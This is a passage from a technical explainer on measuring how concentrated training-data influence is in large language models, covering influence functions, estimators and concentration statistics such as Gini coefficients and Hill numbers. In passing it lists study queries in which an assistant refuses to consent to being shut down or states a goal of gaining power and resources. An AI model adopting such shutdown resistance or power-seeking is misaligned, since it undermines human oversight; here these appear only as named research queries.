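# How concentrated training-data influence is in large language models, and how to measure it

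## What it means for influence to be concentrated

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to the documents the model learned from. A large language model can learn from billions of documents, and an attribution method scores each one by how much it contributed to a particular output. Influence is concentrated to the extent that a few documents account for most of the total score, rather than a very large number of documents each contributing a little.

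How concentrated influence is helps indicate what kind of process produced a model's output. A response that rests on a handful of documents may be close to recitation, and someone who wants to correct it or credit its sources can start with those documents. If the response rests on millions of documents, there may be no source to point to. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports a result between these extremes for models of up to 52 billion parameters. A small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, yet any single training sequence has only a slight effect. Explaining how both can be true requires a definition of influence.

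### The counterfactual and the formula

The definition starts from an experiment that almost nobody runs. The experimenter adds one more copy of a document to a model's training data, or removes the existing copy, and retrains the model from scratch. They then compare the log-probability of the completion in a query, meaning a prompt together with a completion, before and after the change. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) describes the removal version, leave-one-out retraining, as an idealized attribution method.

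An influence function estimates the outcome without the second training run. The technique comes from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to large language models.

1. Give the document an adjustable extra weight ε in the training objective, which is otherwise the average loss over N documents. Setting ε to 1/N adds one copy; setting it to −1/N removes one.
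2. Ask how the best parameters move as ε leaves zero. At the old optimum the slope of the average loss is zero, and the extra term upsets that balance. To first order, the parameters must shift by ε times the inverse curvature of the loss times the document's gradient.
3. Multiply that shift by the gradient of the query, which converts a movement of the parameters into a change in the completion's log-probability.

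With both gradients taken of log-probabilities, so that the minus signs cancel, the influence score for one added copy is

s = (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here *q* is the query gradient. It points in the direction that a small parameter change should take to raise the completion's log-probability fastest, and it is the same for every document. The document gradient *d* points in the direction that training on the document pushes the parameters. It tends to be long when the model predicts the document badly. Koh and Liang show that in a logistic regression, points with high training loss get more influence, so outliers can dominate.

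*H* is the curvature (the Hessian) of the average training loss, which measures how steeply the loss on all the data rises as the parameters move away from the optimum in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its role as the "resistance" of the other training points. If the rest of the corpus makes the loss rise steeply in some direction, one document can hardly move the model that way. For example, if the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the same product of gradients counts a hundred times as much along the second. The factor 1/N appears because one copy is one part in N of the training data. "Document" is a loose term here, since Grosse and colleagues scored sequences of 512 tokens.

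The derivation assumes that training found a single exact minimum of a convex loss. The formula works well when this holds. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. They removed each image in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

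Language models do not meet the assumption, since developers stop training before convergence and many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*, where *G* is an approximation to the curvature that is never negative in any direction and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse stable. With this change, the score estimates how the current parameters would shift if the model had to fit the added document better under a penalty for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. This more local counterfactual is called the proximal Bregman response function. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammatical generalization, also takes it to be what influence functions approximate in neural networks. How well it agrees with full retraining has to be tested separately.

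### Why nobody simply retrains

Exact leave-one-out scores need one training run per document, so a corpus of a billion documents (an illustrative figure) would need a billion pretraining runs. Even these runs would not give reliable scores, because *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data already differ, and that difference would probably hide an effect of a thousandth of a nat unless one averaged over many runs for each document.

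The formula avoids the retraining but still takes a lot of computation, because it needs a gradient for every document scored. Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they put in the millions of dollars. In practice, researchers score a candidate set, usually a small part of the corpus.

### Families of estimators

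EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the same formula but makes the curvature practical to compute. It treats each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale along each eigenvector of this approximation. The fit takes a lot of compute, but it is done once per model and can be reused for every query.

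Plain gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and multiplies *q* by *d* directly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interpret it as an estimate of how one small training step on the document would affect the query. Leaving out the curvature can change the results considerably. When Koh and Liang tried this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

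A third approach follows the training run itself. It differentiates back through the training steps to find how a slightly smaller weight on one document would have changed the final parameters. This does not require convergence, but a direct implementation has to store every intermediate state. SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, divides the run into segments and treats gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each, so it needs only a few saved checkpoints (six in their experiments). *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly, holding the initialization and the order of the data fixed. Its scores apply to one specific model, whereas most methods try to estimate what a freshly trained model would do on average. *MAGIC* also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether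 it does depends on the training recipe.

Finally, one can retrain on random subsets of the data instead of once per document. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training photographs. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a classifier's output from which training images were in its subset. Each training image's coefficient is its influence score for that test image. According to *DsDm* (2024), this approach requires training thousands of models or more, which limits it to small models and datasets.

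These measure different quantities, so one is not simply a more accurate version of another. Li and colleagues computed the effects of removing a training example and of increasing its weight exactly for a small classifier. The two ranked the training examples differently, and approximation error cannot explain the difference. A concentration figure therefore applies to the counterfactual it was computed for and may not hold for another.

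### Signs and nats

A positive score means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the completion, and a negative score means that it would lower it. The signs are reversed in work that measures loss instead. In the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), for example, a positive value marks a harmful training point, one that increases the test loss. Two lists of top documents may therefore use opposite signs, so it is worth checking before comparing them.

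Scores are in nats, the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms. A score of 1 nat means that the probability of the whole completion is multiplied by e, about 2.72. Small scores convert almost directly into percentages: 0.1 nat is a gain of about 10.5 percent, and 0.001 nat is a gain of about 0.1 percent. These gains are relative, so a completion with a probability of one in a million remains very improbable after a gain of 1 nat.

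A "share" of influence is also hard to define because scores can be positive or negative. At an exact minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all the training documents sum to zero, so by the formula their scores also sum to zero for any query. A percentage of that total is meaningless. The usual solution is to discard the negative scores and define the top-k share as the fraction of total positive influence that comes from the k highest-scoring documents.

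### Ten documents and two queries

The scores below, in nats, are invented for illustration. They cover a candidate set of ten documents, ranked separately for each of two queries.

| Rank of document | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.13 |
| 3 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| 4 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 5 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| 6 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| 7 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| 8 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
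| 9 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Total positive influence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Net total | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two queries have identical totals, but influence is concentrated for query A and diffuse for query B. For query A, the top document holds 60 percent of the positive influence and the top three hold 88 percent. For query B, the figures are 14 and 40 percent, close to the 12.5 and 37.5 percent that eight equally influential documents would give.

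### Share, absolute effect and effect of removal

A document's share of the influence doesn't show how much the output depends on it, because the share stays the same when every score is scaled equally. If we divide every score for query A by 1,000, the top document still holds 60 percent of the influence, but its score is now 0.0006 nats, and adding or removing one copy changes the probability of the completion by about 0.06 percent. This is how both halves of Anthropic's answer can be true at once. A document can also have a large effect but a small share. For example, a document with a score of 1 nat holds only half a percent of the influence if the positive scores for that query add up to 200 nats.

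The share and the absolute effect don't determine whether the output would change if the top documents were removed, partly because that also depends on the margin between the completion and the runner-up. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model prints whichever completion is most probable. In query A, the completion has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, a gap of 2.9 nats. If the scores are accurate, removing the top three documents lowers the completion's log-probability by 0.88 nats, so the output stays the same. The output is easier to change in query B, even though influence there is more diffuse. Suppose its two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, a gap of 0.13 nats. Removing the top document alone lowers the completion's log-probability by 0.14 nats, which puts the runner-up ahead if its own probability doesn't change.

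The other reason is that the effects of documents are not independent. Bae and colleagues note that most attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up their individual scores. If fifty web pages state the same fact in nearly the same words, removing one makes little difference as long as the other forty-nine remain, so each page gets a low score and the fifty scores add up to little. But if all fifty are removed, the model may no longer be able to reproduce the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues count missing group effects among the weaknesses of the leave-one-out objective itself, so even a perfect estimator of that objective would miss them.

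*Datamodels* makes a claim about removal. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4 percent of the training set) chosen for that test image is enough to make the classifier get it wrong. This result does not show what share of the total positive influence those training images hold, and each may have a negligible effect alone.

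## The first measurement in large language models

Before 2023, the largest models researchers had studied with influence functions were vision models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to language models more than a hundred times that size and asked, among other things, how concentrated the influence on an output is. In a talk about the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) recalled that the team did not know what to expect.

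### What they scored

The team studied four pretrained models, with roughly 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The simplest queries complete a fact, such as "Water is composed of" followed by "hydrogen and oxygen". Others contain arithmetic, code, translations or famous quotations, and many come from conversations with an AI assistant. In the "shutdown" query, for example, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and the completion is a refusal.

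The team used EK-FAC to score 512-token sequences from the pretraining data. They included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. MLP parameters make up most of a transformer, but the team acknowledges that this choice probably misses some influence.

Most of the computation goes into the training gradients, which do not depend on the query, so one can compute each gradient once and use it for many queries. Memory limits how many queries can be processed together, because each query gradient, after multiplication by the inverse curvature, is as large as the parameters it covers. The team compressed these query gradients into low-rank matrices, which changed the scores very little, and could then process about 50 queries together.

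This made it practical to scan more than 5 million sequences without TF-IDF filtering, which shortlists sequences by the words they share with the query and had biased earlier results. The researchers estimated that, for most queries, 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the ten most influential from the filtered set. They scanned at least 10 million in their later experiments. Even this was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores than any they found.

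### The shape of the tail

For each query on the 52-billion-parameter model, the team fitted several standard distributions to the scores of the top 500 sequences, about 0.01 percent of those scanned. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, doubling the score threshold always cuts the fraction of sequences above it by the same factor, so the fraction falls along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Under an exponential distribution, the line would bend downward, and very high scores would be much rarer.

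The paper gives exponents for three queries: 2.1 for "paperclips_large", 2.28 for "shutdown" and 2.57 for "water". A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. It also says that the fitted distributions for these queries have an infinite standard deviation. This is true if the exponent describes the density of the scores, but not if it describes the fraction above a threshold, as in the paper's printed formula. Any finite set of scores has a finite standard deviation, but when the fitted distribution's standard deviation is infinite, the measured value tends to keep growing as the scan gets larger, because the scan keeps finding scores much larger than the earlier ones.

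The team then tested whether a power law plausibly described the scores. They generated synthetic samples from each fitted power law and measured how far each sample deviated from it. The p-value is the fraction of synthetic samples that fit worse than the real scores did. A value near zero means the real scores fit worse than almost all the synthetic samples. The paper uses a threshold of 0.1.

| Query | Subject of the completion | p-value |
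|---|---|---|
| shutdown | Refusal to consent to being shut down | 0.92 |
| bullet | Path of a bullet without gravity or air resistance | 0.69 |
| paperclips_large | Paperclip production by a model that has grown tenfold | 0.60 |
| rot23 | A coded message about making paperclips | 0.58 |
| paperclips | A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | 0.43 |
| superintelligent | An assistant's goal of gaining power and resources | 0.10 |
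| objective | An assistant's account of its objective function | 0.01 |
| water | Hydrogen and oxygen | 0.01 |

The authors report that the test rejects the power law for two of the eight queries, "objective" and "water". The "superintelligent" query is exactly at the threshold after rounding, so a strict reader might count three. The exponent of 2.57 for "water", one of the three quoted, describes a tail for which the test rejected a power law.

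The choice of queries also limits the result. In six of the eight, an assistant talks about itself or about paperclips. The only simple factual completion, "water", failed the test. The evidence for a power law therefore comes mostly from role-playing and similar conversations, though one query is too few to conclude that factual recall behaves differently.

### Shares of the total

The team measured concentration more directly in the 22-billion-parameter model, where the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

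For comparison, if half of all sequences had positive scores and those scores were all equal, the top 1 percent would hold 2 percent of the total positive influence. The measured shares are 6 to 26 times as high, so influence is clearly uneven for every query. But at the low end of that range, 88 percent of the positive influence lies outside the top 1 percent. Anthropic wrote in its summary that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence. For many queries, the paper's figures don't support that claim unless "a small fraction" means considerably more than 1 percent.

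These shares don't follow from the exponents. The exponents describe how the most extreme scores fall off, whereas the shares depend on all the positive scores, including the many small ones. In an illustrative scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1 percent would be 50,000 sequences, a hundred times as many as the 500 used in each power-law fit. The two results also come from different models.

### How large the scores are

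Even the highest scores were small in absolute terms. Across the eight queries plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had a score above 1 nat, and scores above 0.1 nats (about a 10 percent increase in the completion's probability) were rare.

The paper compares this with the information content of the completion, which it estimates at much more than 1 nat. To illustrate, a completion with a probability of one in a million carries 13.8 nats, so a sequence with a score of 0.1 would account for less than 1 percent of it. The paper concludes that the model learned these completions from the collective contributions of many training examples rather than from one or a handful.

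This argument is most convincing for long answers. For a short fact, it depends heavily on what the scores are compared with. If the trained model gives "hydrogen and oxygen" a probability of 0.8 (an illustrative figure), the completion carries only 0.22 nats of information. The premise then holds only if "information content" means how improbable the completion was before training.

The limit of 1 nat doesn't apply to the smaller models either. On the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequence for a comic answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada scores 2.57, enough to multiply the completion's probability by 13. That sequence is a blog post about the band Nickelback, which the completion happens to mention. For an arithmetic problem about selling clips, a text that mostly repeats unrelated tokens scores 1.089.

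The team asked crowdworkers to describe some of the most influential sequences for seven queries, and the paper's appendix gives the scores of those sequences. The table shows the highest of these scores for each of four of the queries.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |
| Path of a bullet without gravity | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
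| How inflation is measured | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| First US president | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.014 |

For all four, the top score is several times lower on the largest model than on either of the smaller ones. The first sequence in each list also stands out little from the others. For the Mount Doom query on the 52-billion-parameter model, the six scores run from 0.119 down to 0.097. The scores for inflation fall faster, from 0.055 to 0.033 and then 0.022, but no single sequence dominates. A high score may not always be genuine, since sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query.

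### Low scores and memorized text

Low individual scores do not rule out memorization. To check that their method could detect memorization, the team ran six queries built from famous passages that the assistant could complete from memory. In every case, the top sequences contained the exact passage, but the scores varied widely. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, which would mean a 57 percent increase in the probability of the completion. The top sequence for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored 0.009, which would mean an increase of less than 1 percent.

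The second result makes sense if the quotation appears many times in the training data, as a famous line probably does. Adding or removing one copy would then change almost nothing, as with the fifty web pages that all state one fact. A low top score is therefore evidence against dependence on a single document, but we can't tell from it whether many different documents each taught the model something or the same sentence appeared many times.

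Telling these apart requires reading the most influential sequences. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" did this and found no clear case in which the assistant's output copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, except for famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorization. It leaves open the possibility that the model memorized sequences in subtler ways.

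### How influence can be heavy-tailed and diffuse at once

A heavy tail means that the top scores are many times larger than typical ones. Whether influence is diffuse depends instead on how many sequences make up a large part of the total, and on how much each one matters on its own.

Suppose the highest score for a query is 0.1 nats, and each time the score falls by a factor of 10, the number of sequences at or above it grows by a factor of 100. Then 100 sequences score at least 0.01 nats, and 10,000 score at least 0.001. This is a heavy-tailed power law. The numbers below are illustrative and cover only these 10,000 sequences.

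| Group | Combined score (nats) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Top sequence | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Top 100 | 1.86 | 9% |
| All 10,000 | 19.85 | 100% |

The top sequence has a hundred times the influence of the last one, and the top 1 percent have about nine times the influence they would have if all scores were equal. But the top sequence accounts for half a percent of the total, and deleting it would lower the probability of the completion by less than 10 percent.

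Because the corpus contains millions of sequences, one percent of it is still tens of thousands. Grosse described the distribution as very sparse, but said that a fairly large number of documents, in absolute terms, contribute significant influence.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The paper describes the share of positive influence as a very crude measure that probably understates concentration. Part of the distribution may behave like a random walk, in which unrelated sequences push the completion's probability up and down by small amounts that largely cancel out. Discarding the negative scores leaves only the upward pushes, which makes the total too large and the top sequences' share of it too small.

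Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant sequences contribute 10 nats, while millions of unrelated ones contribute 30 nats upward and 30 downward. The net effect is 10 nats, all of it from the relevant sequences, but they account for only 25 percent of the positive total of 40 nats. The researchers did not know of a good way to correct for this. The range of 12 to 52 percent could therefore partly reflect how much cancelling influence there is for each query, as well as how concentrated the relevant influence is.

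The models studied also differ from the assistant whose answers supplied many of the queries, which had been fine-tuned and ran on a larger model than any of the four. The scores come from pretrained models and pretraining data. In the paper's interpretation, they show which sequences helped make a response available before fine-tuning began. They don't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response and not another.

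The method is difficult to extend to fine-tuning because the final parameters depend heavily on how the optimizer arrives at one of many possible solutions, and influence functions do not model that process. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) attempts the extension by fitting EK-FAC separately to the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but the largest model it tests is dolly-v2-3b, which is much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model.

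The accuracy check is also limited, because it compared the team's scores with the proximal Bregman response function, the more local counterfactual introduced earlier, instead of retraining a language model with and without particular sequences. The team ran the check on small regression and image models and on the 810-million-parameter language model, with 500 training points per measurement. EK-FAC agreed with this proxy much better than plain gradient similarity did, and about as well as a far slower standard method. The paper explicitly leaves open how well the proxy matches the effect of real training.

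Even agreement with the proxy is weak evidence about concentration. The team measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by a constant. A high correlation therefore does not confirm that a score of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1 nats, and the argument that no sequence contributes much depends on that scale. The comparison also used only 500 points, while the top 0.01 percent of a scan of 5 million determine the exponent. The scores could correlate well overall and still be wrong in that top fraction.

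Training experiments did support another of the team's findings, that the scores dropped sharply when a training sequence named the completion before the prompt. An example is "George Washington was the first President" for a query that asks who the first president was. Grosse reported that other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order and found that it did no better than chance when the order was reversed. This result supports using the scores to identify what kind of text matters, but it does not test how influence is distributed over millions of sequences.

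## Choosing a statistic for concentration

Grosse and colleagues measured a range of 12 to 52 percent using one statistic, the top 1 percent's share of influence, and one way of handling negative scores. Other statistics can make the same scores look much more or less concentrated. In an example below, 100 documents out of a million hold a fifth of the influence, and the effective number of documents is either 2,500 or 261,000, depending on the formula.

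Most of the formulas come from outside machine learning. Ecologists use some of them to measure whether a few species make up most of a community, and Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, brought the main ones into a single family. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures that signal-processing researchers use to tell whether a few coefficients contain most of a signal's energy.

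### What to do with negative scores

The total used to calculate a share can be the sum of the positive scores, the sum of the absolute values or the net sum. For query A in the ten-document example at the start, the three totals give these results.

| Total | Value (nats) | Share of top document | Share of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores only | 1.00 | 60% | 88% |
| Absolute values | 1.10 | 55% | 80% |
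| Net sum | 0.90 | 67% | 98% |

The net sum's one advantage is that random positive and negative scores cancel out. In the earlier illustration of cancelling scores, the relevant documents hold 25 percent of the positive total, 14 percent of the absolute total, and 100 percent of the net sum. But shares of a net sum can exceed 100 percent (the eight positive documents for query A hold 111 percent), and they become arbitrarily large as the sum approaches zero.

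A statistic computed on absolute values instead measures how many documents moved the completion's probability in either direction. Hurley and Rickard define all their measures on magnitudes, so code written for signal processing may count a document that lowered the probability as if it had raised it.

The positive total suits questions about which documents support an output, and it helps to analyze the negative scores separately in the same way. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for 5 million documents and found that the negative part of the ranking looked much like the positive part. The net sum is still worth reporting in nats, because its gap from the positive total shows how much of the positive influence the negative scores offset.

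### Shares, ranks and the Lorenz curve

We keep the n documents with positive scores and divide each score by the sum of those scores, which gives each document a share. The shares add up to 1. We then sort the shares from largest to smallest and write p_r for the share at rank r.

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k share | C(k) = p_1 + … + p_k | How much influence do the k highest-scoring documents hold? |
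| Documents needed for a share c | Smallest k for which C(k) ≥ c | How far down the ranking must someone go to cover that much influence? |
| Gini coefficient | G = 1 − (2/n) Σ (r − ½) p_r | How far is the whole ranking from equality? |
| Exponential of the entropy | N₁ = exp(−Σ p_r ln p_r) | How many equal documents would give this entropy? |
| Inverse sum of squared shares | N₂ = 1 / Σ p_r² | How many equal documents would give this sum of squares? |
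| L2/L1 ratio | √(Σ p_r²) | How close is the ranking to a single document holding everything? |

The top-k share is the easiest statistic to explain, but it ignores how influence is distributed within the top k. A share of 20 percent for the top 100 documents could mean 0.2 percent each, or 19 percent for one document and almost nothing for the other 99. The inverse measure uses the same ranking, but starts with a given share and counts how many of the top documents are needed to reach it.

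A Lorenz curve shows every top-k share at once. With documents ordered from the smallest score to the largest, it plots the cumulative share of influence against the cumulative share of documents. If all scores are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it lies below the diagonal, and the share of the top 1 percent is 1 minus the curve's height at 99 percent of documents.

The Gini coefficient G is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It equals 1 − (2R − 1)/n, where R is the average rank of the documents, weighted by their shares. If all scores are equal, R is (n + 1)/2 and G is 0. If one document holds everything, R is 1 and G is 1 − 1/n, which is almost 1 for a large candidate set.

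Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini coefficient because it was the only one of their fifteen measures to meet all six of their criteria. One criterion requires that taking from a large coefficient and giving to a smaller one reduces the measured sparsity. Another requires that multiplying every coefficient by the same number leaves the measured sparsity unchanged. All the statistics in the table meet this criterion, so they don't change when Ruis and colleagues divide each query's scores by the information content of its completion.

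### Effective numbers of documents

An effective number converts an index into a count. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) defines it as the number of equally common species that would produce the same index value. For attribution, the species are documents and their abundances are their shares of the influence.

The sum of squared shares is the probability that two small units of influence, drawn at random, belong to the same document. If N documents have equal influence, this probability is 1/N, so its inverse gives an effective number of documents. Physicists call this inverse the participation ratio.

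Hill showed that this number, the exponential of the entropy and the plain count of species belong to one family, now known as the Hill numbers:

N_q = (Σ p_r^q)^(1/(1−q))

The parameter q controls how much weight large shares get. At q = 0, every document with a positive score counts as one, however small the score. At q = 2, the formula gives the inverse sum of squared shares. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but it converges to the exponential of the entropy as q approaches 1. As q goes to infinity, it approaches 1/p_1, which depends only on the top document's share. Jost points out that values of q below 1 favor rare species and values above 1 favor common ones, while q = 1 weighs each species exactly by its frequency.

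Raw indices are hard to compare. For example, ecologists often use 1 − Σ p², which is 0.9996 when N₂ is 2,500 and 0.999999 when N₂ is a million. These values look alike, although the second effective number is 400 times the first.

The L2/L1 ratio divides the square root of the summed squares of the scores by the sum of the scores. It equals 1/√N₂, so it adds no information to N₂. Grosse and colleagues applied it to the tokenwise influences within each sequence and marked the sequence as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3. This threshold corresponds to an effective number of 2.25 tokens, which is easier to picture.

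Hurley and Rickard list the L2/L1 ratio as failing the criterion that adding the same amount to every coefficient should reduce sparsity. This appears to be a mistake. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to the values 1, 3 and 5 lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires. They also find that the Hoyer measure passes, and for a fixed number of coefficients that measure is a rescaled version of the L2/L1 ratio, so the ratio should pass too.

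### A million documents

Suppose 100 documents score 0.05 nats each and another 999,900 score 0.00002 nats each. The first group totals 5 nats and the second almost exactly 20, so the top-100 share is 20 percent.

One fifth of the influence belongs to documents that each hold about 1/500 of the total, and the other four fifths to documents that each hold about 1/1,250,000. The effective number of documents is about 2,500 by squared shares (N₂) and about 261,000 by entropy (N₁). Both figures are correct, and they differ because the two statistics average these shares in different ways.

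- N₂ takes the ordinary weighted average of these shares, 0.2 × 1/500 + 0.8 × 1/1,250,000, and inverts it. The second term is negligible, so the result is almost exactly 500/0.2 = 2,500.
- N₁ takes the weighted geometric average. The result is 500^0.2 × 1,250,000^0.8, or about 261,000, and most of it comes from the small documents.

N₂ therefore mainly describes the top of the ranking. If the same 20 nats came from 10 million tiny scores instead of one million, N₂ would still be about 2,500, while N₁ would rise to about 1.65 million. This makes N₂ safer when most of the small scores are unreliable, but more vulnerable to errors in the few largest scores, because it squares them. If one of the 100 top documents held 19 of the group's 20 percentage points, N₂ would be only about 28.

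An effective number isn't the number of documents someone would have to inspect. In this example, the top 2,500 documents hold only 20.2 percent of the influence, barely more than the top 100, and the top 261,000 hold 41 percent. It takes about 375,000 documents to reach half. The first 100 documents hold 20 percent and the next percentage point requires another 12,500, a sharp bend in the ranking that no single number shows.

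### What counts as one document

All these statistics depend on what the researcher counts as one item. Grosse and colleagues scored passages of 512 tokens, as did Ruis and colleagues, who call these passages documents and explain that longer ones usually span several topics and are hard to interpret. A web page of 5,120 tokens would be ranked as ten items, so its influence could be divided among ten ranks, whereas scoring whole pages would put that influence at one rank.

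Whole documents pose a different problem because their lengths vary. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes a training set in which one source supplies 54 percent of the documents but only 28 percent of the words, while another supplies 6 percent of the documents and 25 percent of the words. Suppose, for illustration, that influence is proportional to word count. The second source's documents would then have 25 percent of the influence, even though none of their words had more influence than any other word. Grouping by source would change the result again, because the effective number can't exceed the number of sources.

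Duplicates can distort the result even more. Suppose we replace query A's top document, which has a score of 0.60, with 100 duplicates that have a score of 0.006 each. The total influence stays the same.

| Statistic, positive scores only | One document | 100 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top document | 60% | 20% |
| Share of top three | 88% | 33% |
| Documents needed for half the influence | 1 | 24 |
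| Gini coefficient | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Effective number by entropy (N₁) | 3.5 | 55.6 |
| Effective number by squared shares (N₂) | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| L2/L1 ratio | 0.64 | 0.23 |

By every statistic, influence now looks much more diffuse, but 60 percent of it still comes from one text. This result doesn't depend on the duplicates having tiny scores. If each of the 100 duplicates kept the full score of 0.60, N₂ would be even higher, at 101, even though the text they share would account for 99 percent of the influence.

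Ecologists faced the same problem with similar species. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) says that a diversity measure should stay the same when two identical species are merged. It also notes that ordinary Hill numbers don't account for similarity. They treat two copies of a page as if they were as distinct as two unrelated pages, so the researcher has to merge near-duplicates before computing them.

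Uniform duplication is less of a problem. Jost describes a doubling property, which Hill introduced, where splitting every species into two equal halves doubles the effective number, whatever the original shares. The book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves the general version for every order q. If every document in a corpus had 100 equal copies, one could divide the effective number by 100. But in a real corpus, a famous quotation may appear thousands of times and a forum post once, so no single correction factor exists.

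Merging requires a score for the whole cluster. The obvious choice is the sum of its members' scores, but this is another assumption, because additive group scores ignore interactions between training examples, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains. For copies of one text, such as the fifty web pages earlier, the sum may be far below the effect of removing them all, so a concentration figure computed after merging could still understate how much the output depends on that text.

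The best unit depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to credit publishers should group by source, while someone who wants to remove a text from the training data should group near-duplicates. Passages of 512 tokens suit finding the relevant part of a long page. If the purpose is undecided, computing the statistics for both passages and clusters of near-duplicates shows how much the choice of unit affects the results.

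### Counts, percentages and zeros

The k in a top-k share can be a number of documents or a percentage of them. If k is a number, the share falls as the candidate set grows, even when the mix of scores stays the same. Suppose a second scan covers ten times as many documents as the million-document example and finds the same mix, with 1,000 documents at 0.05 nats and 9,999,000 at 0.00002. The top-100 share falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, and both effective numbers grow tenfold. The top 1 percent share stays at 20.8 percent, and the Gini coefficient also stays the same.

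A percentage is therefore better than a count for comparing scans of different sizes. Hurley and Rickard's Cloning criterion requires a measure to stay the same when a population is combined with an identical copy of itself. They argue that a measure should converge as one draws more values from the same distribution. Top percentage shares eventually do, but they can be slow if the tail is heavy. A count is more useful to someone who can read or remove only a fixed number of documents, say 100, whether the corpus contains a million or a billion.

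A percentage also needs a stated base. Ruis and colleagues use only the positively ranked documents as theirs. If half of all scores are positive, the top 1 percent of all documents are the same documents as the top 2 percent of the positive ones, so figures with different bases aren't comparable.

The Gini coefficient is especially sensitive to scores of zero. Hurley and Rickard require a measure of sparsity to increase when zeros are added, and the Gini coefficient does. If a fraction z of the documents have a score of zero, and G is the coefficient of the rest, the combined coefficient is 1 − (1 − z)(1 − G), which is at least z. Setting negative scores to zero and keeping them in the list therefore pushes the Gini coefficient above 0.5 whenever more than half the scores are negative, even if all the positive scores are equal. Zeros don't affect Hill numbers of order 1 and 2 or the L2/L1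 ratio.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports Gini coefficients for an attribution method that gives many training examples a score of exactly zero. For the fine-tuning dataset SafeRLHF, 68 percent of the scores are zero but the coefficient is 0.12, which is impossible if it includes the zeros. If it covers only the nonzero scores, including the zeros would raise it to 0.72. For another dataset, FLAN, 67 percent of the scores are zero and the coefficient is 0.80. If that figure includes the zeros, the coefficient for the nonzero scores alone is only 0.39. Without knowing whether the reported coefficients include the zeros, a reader can't tell which dataset has the more unequal scores.

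### What pure noise would give

Equal scores are too weak a baseline for concentration. Even if no document had any real influence, estimation errors would make some scores larger than others, and after discarding the negative scores, some documents would still score clearly higher than the rest.

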